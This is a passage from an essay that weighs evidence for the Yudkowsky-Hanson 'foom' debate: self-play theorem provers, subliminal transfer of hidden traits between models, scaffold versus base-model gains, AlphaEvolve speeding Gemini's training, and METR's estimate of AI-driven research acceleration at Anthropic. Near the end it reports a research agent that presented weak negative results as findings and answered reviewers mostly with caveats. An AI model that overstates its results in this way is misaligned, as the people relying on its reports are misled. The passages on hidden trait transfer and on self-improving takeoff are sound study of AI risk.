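Here C is the number of outputs the model has produced, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid and B set when the rise happens and how steep it is. The fitted value of A was 67.1%, about 7% above the ceiling for ordinary reinforcement learning, which practises only on the target theorems. Without the Guide, A was 65.5%. A curve of this form always has a ceiling, so the fit estimates where the gains would end if they level off, but it is not independent evidence that they must level off.

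After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight prover, but it had made up to 1,600 attempts at each theorem (eight per round), while the larger model had made four. A better sign of progress is that self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, although it also had about twice as many attempts.

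The system had outside help besides the compiler and DeepSeek's training. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini removed theorems it classified as impossible to prove, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 examples that taught the Guide to format its ratings correctly. The researchers also read the practice problems during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new kind of flaw. The Guide did not learn during the main run, and the team thinks the hardest problems would require a Guide that keeps learning.

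Other self-training systems differ in how soon they stall. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models learning to answer questions with a search tool made most of their gains within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that reasons about images was still improving in its fifth round. The geospatial system in *RemoteZero* (2026) levelled off after six rounds on a fixed set of questions, then improved again when the researchers repeatedly doubled the set. That stall apparently came from a shortage of new material, the explanation Hanson would have favoured.

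There is also a theoretical argument that self-play need not stall. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats mathematics as a network of related theorems. Under its assumptions, a prover and a problem writer can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially if the network is well connected. However, proving more theorems doesn't necessarily show growing ability, since many of the new ones could be trivial variations. Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to steer the problem writer away from artificially complicated statements.

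### The AlphaGo Zero exchange

The foom debate had already touched on self-play in October 2017, when Google's AI company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had trained on human games of Go. The new program started from random weights, was given only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

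Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. Hanson had treated accumulated knowledge as the main source of ability and therefore as a brake on sudden gains, yet AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about Go over many centuries and played better without it. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, as computers had long done at sorting lists. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero's method was the last such tool that general AI would need, or even close to the last.

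Go suits self-play unusually well because the rules are complete and a program can always tell who won. The Python interpreter and the Lean compiler can check answers just as clearly across a much wider range of problems. *Absolute Zero* found that practice on code also improved a model's performance in mathematics, and that ability is harder to dismiss as narrow than skill at one game. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model inserted bugs into existing software and learned to repair them, and it outperformed a version trained on human-made data throughout training. These results support Yudkowsky's view that a capable learner can learn without much human instruction.

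But all of these language models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they began to train themselves, instead of starting from random weights, and how much they gained depended on what they had learned. With the *Absolute Zero* method, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 3.2 points, less than a third as much as the similarly sized programming version of Qwen2.5-7B. The programming version also started behind the general version in mathematics and finished ahead of it, apparently because it knew more about code. Self-training in language models has so far supported Hanson better than AlphaGo Zero did on the need to inherit human knowledge.

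### Teaching one model with another's output

The *Absolute Zero* method worked on models from both Alibaba and Meta, so a self-training method can spread between developers through publication. Whether what a model has learned can also spread is a separate question. Learning is usually passed on by distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher).

The SEAL experiments contain a small example of one company's model helping another's. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the lists of implications, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on single passages rose from 33.5% to 46.3%, much more than with the lists Qwen wrote before SEAL. The two models had been trained separately, but nobody had to translate between their weights. The facts came from the passages, so GPT-4.1 helped Qwen learn them more than it supplied knowledge of its own. With 200 passages,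 GPT-4.1's lists were slightly less useful than Qwen's own.

The examples that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for the Guide worked in the same way. The DeepSeek model gave its ratings in a usable format 54.7% of the time before training on them and more than 99% of the time afterwards. Learned behaviour can pass between separately trained models when one demonstrates it in text. The other model still has to learn the behaviour itself, as Yudkowsky expected, but it learns from examples that another AI wrote.

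### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Ordinary distillation cannot show whether two models share an internal language, because the text itself states what the student is meant to learn. In the subliminal learning experiments reported in 2025, Cloud and colleagues removed that information from the text. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, trained a student on the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the preference passed to students that shared the teacher's base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

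Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with a skill, which is closer to what the debaters meant by cognitive content. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in strings of words, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and the team removed anything to do with counting letters or spelling. A fresh copy of the same Qwen model trained on these answers reached 59.8%, a gain almost half as large as the teacher's. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, a model of similar size, scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

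A likely explanation is that models with the same starting weights have the same internal connections between unrelated things. If a fondness for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, then training the student to pick those numbers also pushes its weights towards a fondness for owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers may be connected to something else or to nothing.

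Later work has qualified the original result. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models, mostly from the Pythia family and some from the OLMo family, whose training histories they could compare in detail. They counted a run as a success if the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
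|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither, but the same design | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So hidden traits can pass between models with different origins, but in Pythia the effect is usually far weaker. The contrast was smaller among the OLMo models, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points for different ones.

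The advantage of a shared origin largely disappeared when Tang and colleagues let students learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next word. A preference then passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. But the students seem to have learned much of the preference directly from the probabilities of animal names. When the team hid those probabilities in a related test, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. The method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a competitor who sees only a model's text does not have.

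Subliminal learning may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. But nobody has shown that developers could rely on this channel to share skills.

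### Whether separately trained models think in different languages

The Pythia models with the same design but different training histories resemble the two AIs in Yudkowsky's apple argument, which learn separately and end up thinking in different languages. Transfer between these models drops steeply, which supports his argument. For example, a number sequence that conveys "owl" to one model conveys little to another. The Nemotron result suggests the same is true of a useful skill.

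*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, reached the opposite verdict, calling Hanson the clear winner on the exchange of cognitive content. It argued that AI designs had converged on one main type of neural network, as Hanson expected, and that developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can even average the weights of two image generators and get a working combination. But the two models in that example were fine-tuned in different ways, which usually means that they began as copies of one model, and Yudkowsky had already made an exception for AIs in the same code-clade. Reusing one network's learning in a different kind of system is better evidence for Hanson, although it normally takes some further training.

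Yudkowsky was wrong to expect private languages to be such a serious barrier. Nearly all current models also read and write English and Python, and a teacher model can express much of its knowledge in those languages. Some skills may be hard to express that way. But if a model can demonstrate a skill, a competitor can copy it by training on enough of the model's output, without the weights or a shared ancestor. This makes distillation a practical way for companies to catch up.

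## Comparisons of scaffold gains with base model gains

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold usually runs on a model that somebody else trained. If most of the agent's ability comes from that model, its progress depends mostly on the model's developer, whose other customers progress too. Researchers can estimate how much the model contributes by running one scaffold with several models, and one model in several scaffolds.

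### One loop with a stronger and a weaker model

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, tried an early self-improving scaffold with three models. Its core is an improver, a short program that takes a solution s to some task, a scoring function u and a language model L. The improver asks the model for several rewrites of the solution, scores them and returns the best:

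s′ = I(u, s, L)

Since the improver is itself a program, the researchers could also give it its own code to rewrite:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces. Each new improver does the next round of rewriting, while L stays the same.

In the main test, the program had to use labeled strings of ten bits to predict the labels of new strings. Each label shows whether a secret selection of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the given labels are wrong. With OpenAI's GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first few rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by 3% or more. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, though more slowly, partly because many of its edits were harmless changes such as better documentation.

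GPT-3.5 had started ahead, at 65% against GPT-4's 61%, because GPT-4 wrote more elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 often had sensible ideas for improving the improver, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some of its edits would have done little harm to a short solution but badly damaged the improver. All three models began with the same code, so whether the loop made things better or worse depended on the model, which the loop could not change. An improver that GPT-4 had evolved on this puzzle also did better than the original on five other kinds of problem, but it was still using GPT-4, so this result doesn't show whether it would have prevented GPT-3.5's decline.

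These are old models and the main comparison used one small puzzle, but the pattern has recurred. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. A strong model's process did better than two designed by people, but a medium model's did worse.

### Separating the two gains

Four scores are enough to separate the contribution of a better model from that of a better scaffold. Write Y(old, plain) for the old model's score in the plain scaffold, and so on. Then:

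model gain = Y(new, plain) − Y(old, plain)

scaffold gain = Y(old, rich) − Y(old, plain)

interaction = Y(new, rich) − Y(old, plain) − model gain − scaffold gain

The interaction is the gain from changing the scaffold and the model together, minus the sum of the gains from changing each alone. It is positive if the richer scaffold helps the new model more than the old one.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores suitable for comparing scaffold gains with base model gains. The plain scaffold, mini-swe-agent, is about 100 lines of code that let a model run shell commands and do little else. The richer scaffold also instructs the model to write new tools during a task, and reminds it after every step to consider whether another tool would help. One model wrote a file editor that warns when the text to be replaced does not exist, which the usual shell command does not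 do. The agent discards its tools after each task, so its self-modification is briefer than the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 59.8% in the plain scaffold and 63.0% in the richer one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 77.4%. The richer scaffold added 3.2 points for each model, and switching from GPT-5 Mini to Gemini 3 Pro added 14.4 points in either scaffold. Together, the two changes account for the 17.6-point gap between the weakest and strongest combinations. The other two models in this test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained 3.4 and 4.8 points from the richer scaffold, so among these four the scaffold's gain depended only slightly on the model.

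The difference between models was much larger when the researchers included GPT-5 Nano, a weaker model, in a test on 50 of the tasks. Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% when it could write its own tools. It did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 62% to 76%.

The balance is different with other scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) draws on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tested several models in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in the general-purpose scaffold, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and 34%.

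| Models | Scaffolds | Model gain | Scaffold gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini → Gemini 3 Pro | Plain → tool-writing (500 tasks) | 14.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plain → tool-writing (50 tasks) | 18 | −30 | 44 |
| GPT-5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General-purpose → SWE-agent | 22 | 34 | 0 |

The scaffold matters more than the model in the last row because one of the two scaffolds suited the work badly.

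In the middle row, the interaction is larger than either separate gain, and there is no neutral way to divide it between model and scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share. For the question of dependence, it belongs at least as much to the model, because both models received the same instruction to write tools, and the instruction became useful only when a company had trained a model good enough to follow it. Yudkowsky allowed for a threshold below which AIs would be useless at improving AIs. These agents have a modest threshold of their own, which they crossed because of their suppliers' training.

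### Larger comparisons

Public leaderboards contain many more combinations. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, treats the ability of each agent as a sum:

ability = model effect + scaffold effect + effect of the particular pair

He then estimates how much of the variance in ability, a measure of how widely the agents differ, comes from each term.

| Runs compared | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
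| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold appear only together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the score. The second row avoids this problem but has few runs, and its uncertainty interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, gives the firmest estimate, with an interval of 4% to 14%.

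*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also finds that the model matters more than the scaffold. Across its benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the main contrary evidence, drawn from many of the same SWE-bench submissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on its scaffold, a range of 29.8 percentage points. In a sample where models and scaffolds overlapped, the estimated effects of scaffolds spanned 37.6 points and those of models spanned 47.9.

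Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because variance squares every difference and so makes the larger source look more dominant than it is. The square roots of Bulut's shares, 14% and 81%, put the typical scaffold effect at about two-fifths of the typical model effect. On Terminal-Bench, the ratio is about three-tenths. Ranges have the opposite fault, because they depend entirely on the most extreme entries. Scaffold labels can also hide differences between submissions. Three submissions that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold from the company EPAM solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, presumably because EPAM changed the scaffold between submissions.

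Neither analysis establishes causation, because teams choose a model and a scaffold together, and a team with a good model may also put more work into its scaffold. People also built most of these scaffolds, so the figures measure how much scaffolds matter in general and are only indirect evidence of how much an agent can gain by rewriting its own. Based on these figures, a typical change of model probably matters two or three times as much as a typical change of scaffold.

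A better model is also better in almost any scaffold. Bulut estimated each Terminal-Bench model's effect only from runs outside Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' performance in Terminus 2. A customer who buys a better model can therefore expect most of the benefit without knowing what scaffolds other people use with it.

### New models in a minimal scaffold

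The Darwin Gödel Machine brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified after two weeks of search. Several later models beat this in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold that had not been evolved. The SWE-bench maintainers use it to compare models because it gives each one only a simple loop and a command line. GPT-5 Mini had already scored 59.8% with it. By September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% with the same scaffold, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. A team that had left its scaffold unchanged since 2025 could have overtaken the evolved agent by switching models, and Claude Opus 5 would have cost it an average of $1.29 per task.

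Some of the rise may come from memorization, since the tasks are public and Bulut warns that they may have leaked into training data. Developers have also trained recent models on large amounts of real software work, so a new model may have learned habits that an older one got from its scaffold. In that case, an improvement that started in scaffolds ends up in the model's weights, and the developer can sell it to everyone.

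Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much the starting point matters. The model scored 59.5% in the Darwin system's evolved scaffold, and a reported 52.8% in a public run with mini-swe-agent. This comparison is looser because the Darwin scores come from 200 tasks and the mini-swe-agent score from all 500. Bulut also left the public run out of his analysis because its task-by-task file contradicted the reported score. If the 52.8% figure is roughly right, the evolved scaffold was only about 7 points better than a hundred lines of human-written code, and the rest of the model's 40.5-point gain made up for a poor start.

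Strong models can still benefit from scaffold rewriting, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Ren and colleagues' experiment. A scaffold search can cost a few dollars, while training a leading model takes enormous resources. But the developer spreads the training cost over all its customers, so the larger gain from a new model may look cheaper to each customer than the gain from a scaffold search.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

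AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, contributed to an improvement outside its scaffold. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. It puts some of the better programs into a prompt, and Gemini models generate changes to the code. A smaller, faster model generates many changes, while a larger one generates fewer but better changes. Automatic evaluators then run and score the new programs, which go into the database for later rounds.

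For Gemini, AlphaEvolve worked on a matrix multiplication kernel. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. Large matrices do not fit into a chip's fast memory, so the kernel divides them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the hardware. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one by timing candidates on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of the shapes and kept the other half to test the rule it found.

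The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The gap between the two numbers shows how small a part of training the kernel is. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If f is the kernel's share of total training time, then:

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

This gives an f of about 5%, so even a kernel that took no time would have cut training time by only about 5%. Larger savings have to come from other parts of the process. Halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1%.

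The search also saved engineers' time. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports that this kind of optimisation takes several months by hand and days with the agent, while the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives weeks for the work by hand. Both also report that AlphaEvolve made another kernel, used when a model runs, about 32% faster, and that a scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

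A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also reported that the agent had taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a store of frequently used data, when the work had previously taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% reduction remains the only published measure of how much this loop has improved the making of its own model. That figure does not measure whether the resulting Gemini was any better at running AlphaEvolve.

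Much else in the process came from outside the loop:

- **Chips and existing code.** AlphaEvolve tested its ideas on TPUs that Google had already built. It changed how the kernel divided its work and left the mathematical operation alone.
- **Data.** The matrix shapes came from the kernel's users. For the scheduling rule, Google supplied records of past workloads and a simulator of its data centres.
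- **Evaluation.** According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the program that scores AlphaEvolve's attempts. Human experts also checked the final version of the faster kernel for running models, and TPU designers checked a change to a chip circuit.
- **Staff.** People chose the problems and put the results to use. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, they spent many months working out how to state and score their problems so that the search found valid solutions.

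The base model mattered for AlphaEvolve too, which did worse at finding ways to multiply matrices when it could use only a small model. It also did worse without the evolutionary search, so neither the model nor the search alone accounts for the results.

### Whether dependence on a supplier favours Hanson

An agent that runs on a purchased model fits Hanson's view that ability rests mostly on inherited content and a wide supply chain. Suppose one customer's agent has improved its scaffold and leads a rival by 3 points. The supplier then releases a model that adds 14 points to both. If the scaffold and model gains do not interact, as in the first row of the table of gains, the lead is still 3 points. The agent's edits did not contribute to the new model, so its early lead has not helped it gain a larger one. The supplier can also copy any scaffold that a customer publishes, while customers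 have no way to copy weights the supplier keeps private.

Yudkowsky could answer that this describes agents still too weak to sustain their own improvement, and that a stronger one might rent computers and train a model itself. Zhang and colleagues write that a Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite its own training scripts, including those for a new base model, but they left this to future work because such training needs so much computing power. That agents now depend on others for better base models does not show that they could never train one themselves.

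A stronger reply, which already applies, is that a company that owns both the model and the loop depends only on itself for the base model. Google trains Gemini, runs AlphaEvolve and designs the TPUs. If AlphaEvolve helps to make a better Gemini, Google benefits before any customer does. Google had used AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for more than a year when it announced the system in May 2025. On this view, the relevant unit is the company, and experiments in which university researchers buy access to a model are weak evidence of what the model's owner could do.

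Hanson can hardly object to treating a company as the unit, since his own imaginary UberTool was one, but he can object that a company also depends on work done elsewhere. AlphaEvolve's database combines published search methods, and Gemini belongs to a family of network designs that most of the industry uses. Google has also chosen to sell access to AlphaEvolve. Tamulevičius, an engineer at the company, announced that any Google Cloud customer could use it, and Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These customers get the search procedure but not necessarily what Google has found with it, and they still depend on Gemini.

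Looking at the company instead of the agent also changes what counts as self-improvement, because a company's progress includes the work of its researchers. A company could pull ahead because it has better staff or more chips, and that progress would be local without being a foom.

The measurements are therefore evidence against a local takeoff led by an agent that runs on a purchased model, but much weaker evidence against one led by a company that makes its own. For such a company, the useful figure would be the share of each new model's improvement that came from its existing AI rather than from its staff and outside suppliers. AlphaEvolve's 1%, which came from one kernel, is a small part of that share.

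## Observation of AI research inside the companies

For a company that trains its own models, the key figure is how much its current AI contributes to building the next one. AlphaEvolve's 1% covers a single kernel at Google. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate this contribution across a whole company, Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

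The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the team worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computation used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

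METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

speed-up = (rise per year since October 2025) / (rise per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brought nearly as much progress as two earlier years. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

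Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise the old pace. Scores from unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But 1.9 only compares two average rates. Anthropic could have doubled its pace and then stayed there, whereas a foom requires the pace to keep rising.

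The benchmarks also limit what the result shows. METR says that Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of them, and that it is uncertain how benchmark scores relate to ability elsewhere. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and that most benchmarks use the same kind of problem. Models may therefore have improved most at the kind of task that the index measures, and less at the judgement that research requires.

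Salvaggio says Anthropic commissioned the report. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says it took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR still depended on Anthropic for access. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, and midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a finding that its research was speeding up could help the sale. However, Mowshowitz reports that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they hoped to find.

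### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase of 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation with the estimate of 1.4 gives about 1.3.

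Training compute is not the only kind a company uses. Researchers also need computing power for the experiments that show which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more of it. He uses a model in which the rate of software progress P depends on research labour L, whether human or AI, and on research compute C:

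P ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

For software progress to become 2.5 times as fast, labour would have had to rise 5.3-fold if compute for experiments stayed the same, but only 3-fold if that compute doubled. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra research compute is counted.

METR's figure and Tadepalli's partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could call the whole gain an effect of AI. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for the foom debate. Anthropic has to get the extra chips from suppliers, and a rival with enough money can buy them too, so the gain from those chips is neither self-improvement nor naturally confined to one company.

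Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the speed-up to what it implies about researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
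2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not grow faster, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Cotra stresses that the figure of 10 is very uncertain. She notes that it agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and cited its own past research on how badly people judge such effects. The second step also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster, which Tadepalli disputes. If it did, researchers could have made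 the same progress with a much smaller boost from AI.

### What the redactions imply about sharing

Cotra reports that Anthropic also removed from the public report METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. In all, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe the missing material in general terms: intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the figure that matters most to the foom debate.

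Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If the company is right, the information is useful to developers with different models, code and staff. This counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that improvements would stay where they arose because other systems could not easily use them. But it fits the local scenario he described in 2013, in which the leading projects guard their methods as hedge funds do, since secrecy can keep an advance inside one company even if the advance would work elsewhere.

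Hanson expected a project that refused to share its advances to fall behind those that pooled theirs. Anthropic's situation is somewhat different because it can withhold its own results and still read everyone else's. Withholding hurts it only if many competitors do the same and published research becomes scarce, or if others refuse to deal with a company that shares nothing.

The redactions are still only modest evidence that Anthropic's methods would transfer. Much of what METR lists is measurements and forecasts, which could help a rival without revealing any method. A company that learns where another's recent progress came from knows where to focus its own experiments. Anthropic may also have had reasons for secrecy besides the one it gave, such as the coming share sale, and outsiders cannot check its explanation against the removed passages.

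An earlier report shows how much a public version can leave out. Anthropic's public version, from August 2026, described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

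### Why the share of AI-written code does not measure research speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 statement that Clark helped to write, says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," it says, but it warns that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

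According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code, the code accepted into its shared software. This percentage is compatible with very different amounts of code. If employees still wrote as much as before, the company would be producing five times as much code. If the total had not changed, employees would be writing a fifth of what they used to, and the effect on research would depend on what they did with the time saved.

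The volume of code is a somewhat better measure. Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warns that this does not mean 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. A simple formula shows how much the conclusion depends on that part. Let research output R come from code C and from everything else E, such as choosing questions and interpreting results:

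R = C^a × E^(1 − a)

Here a measures how much research output depends on code. If E stays the same and a is one third, 8 times as much code doubles research output. If a is one fifth, output rises by about 50%. In all of Kwa's own models, a researcher's output more than doubles, provided that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That condition is doubtful, since an AI model can easily produce long code where a person would have written a short function. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

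Even an accurate measure of researchers' output would not measure the models' progress. If a team can write ten experiments in the time it used to need for one, but has chips to run only two, most of the new experiments have to wait. Clark makes the more limited claim that AI has automated coding, a major component of AI research, and so speeds up the people working on the rest.

OpenAI also uses its models this way. In July 2026, it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) recounts this and notes that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models does not mention it.

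### Tests of agents that do research alone

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could carry out a research project without help. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access. The agent could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. Each paper's human authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

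The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave its two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent's initial ideas were close to the authors' own, but it tested them on small datasets it had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both runs it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

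The agent also had plenty of warning. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of revisions, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats, although it needed to change the research. It had less trouble detecting that something was wrong than deciding what to do about it.

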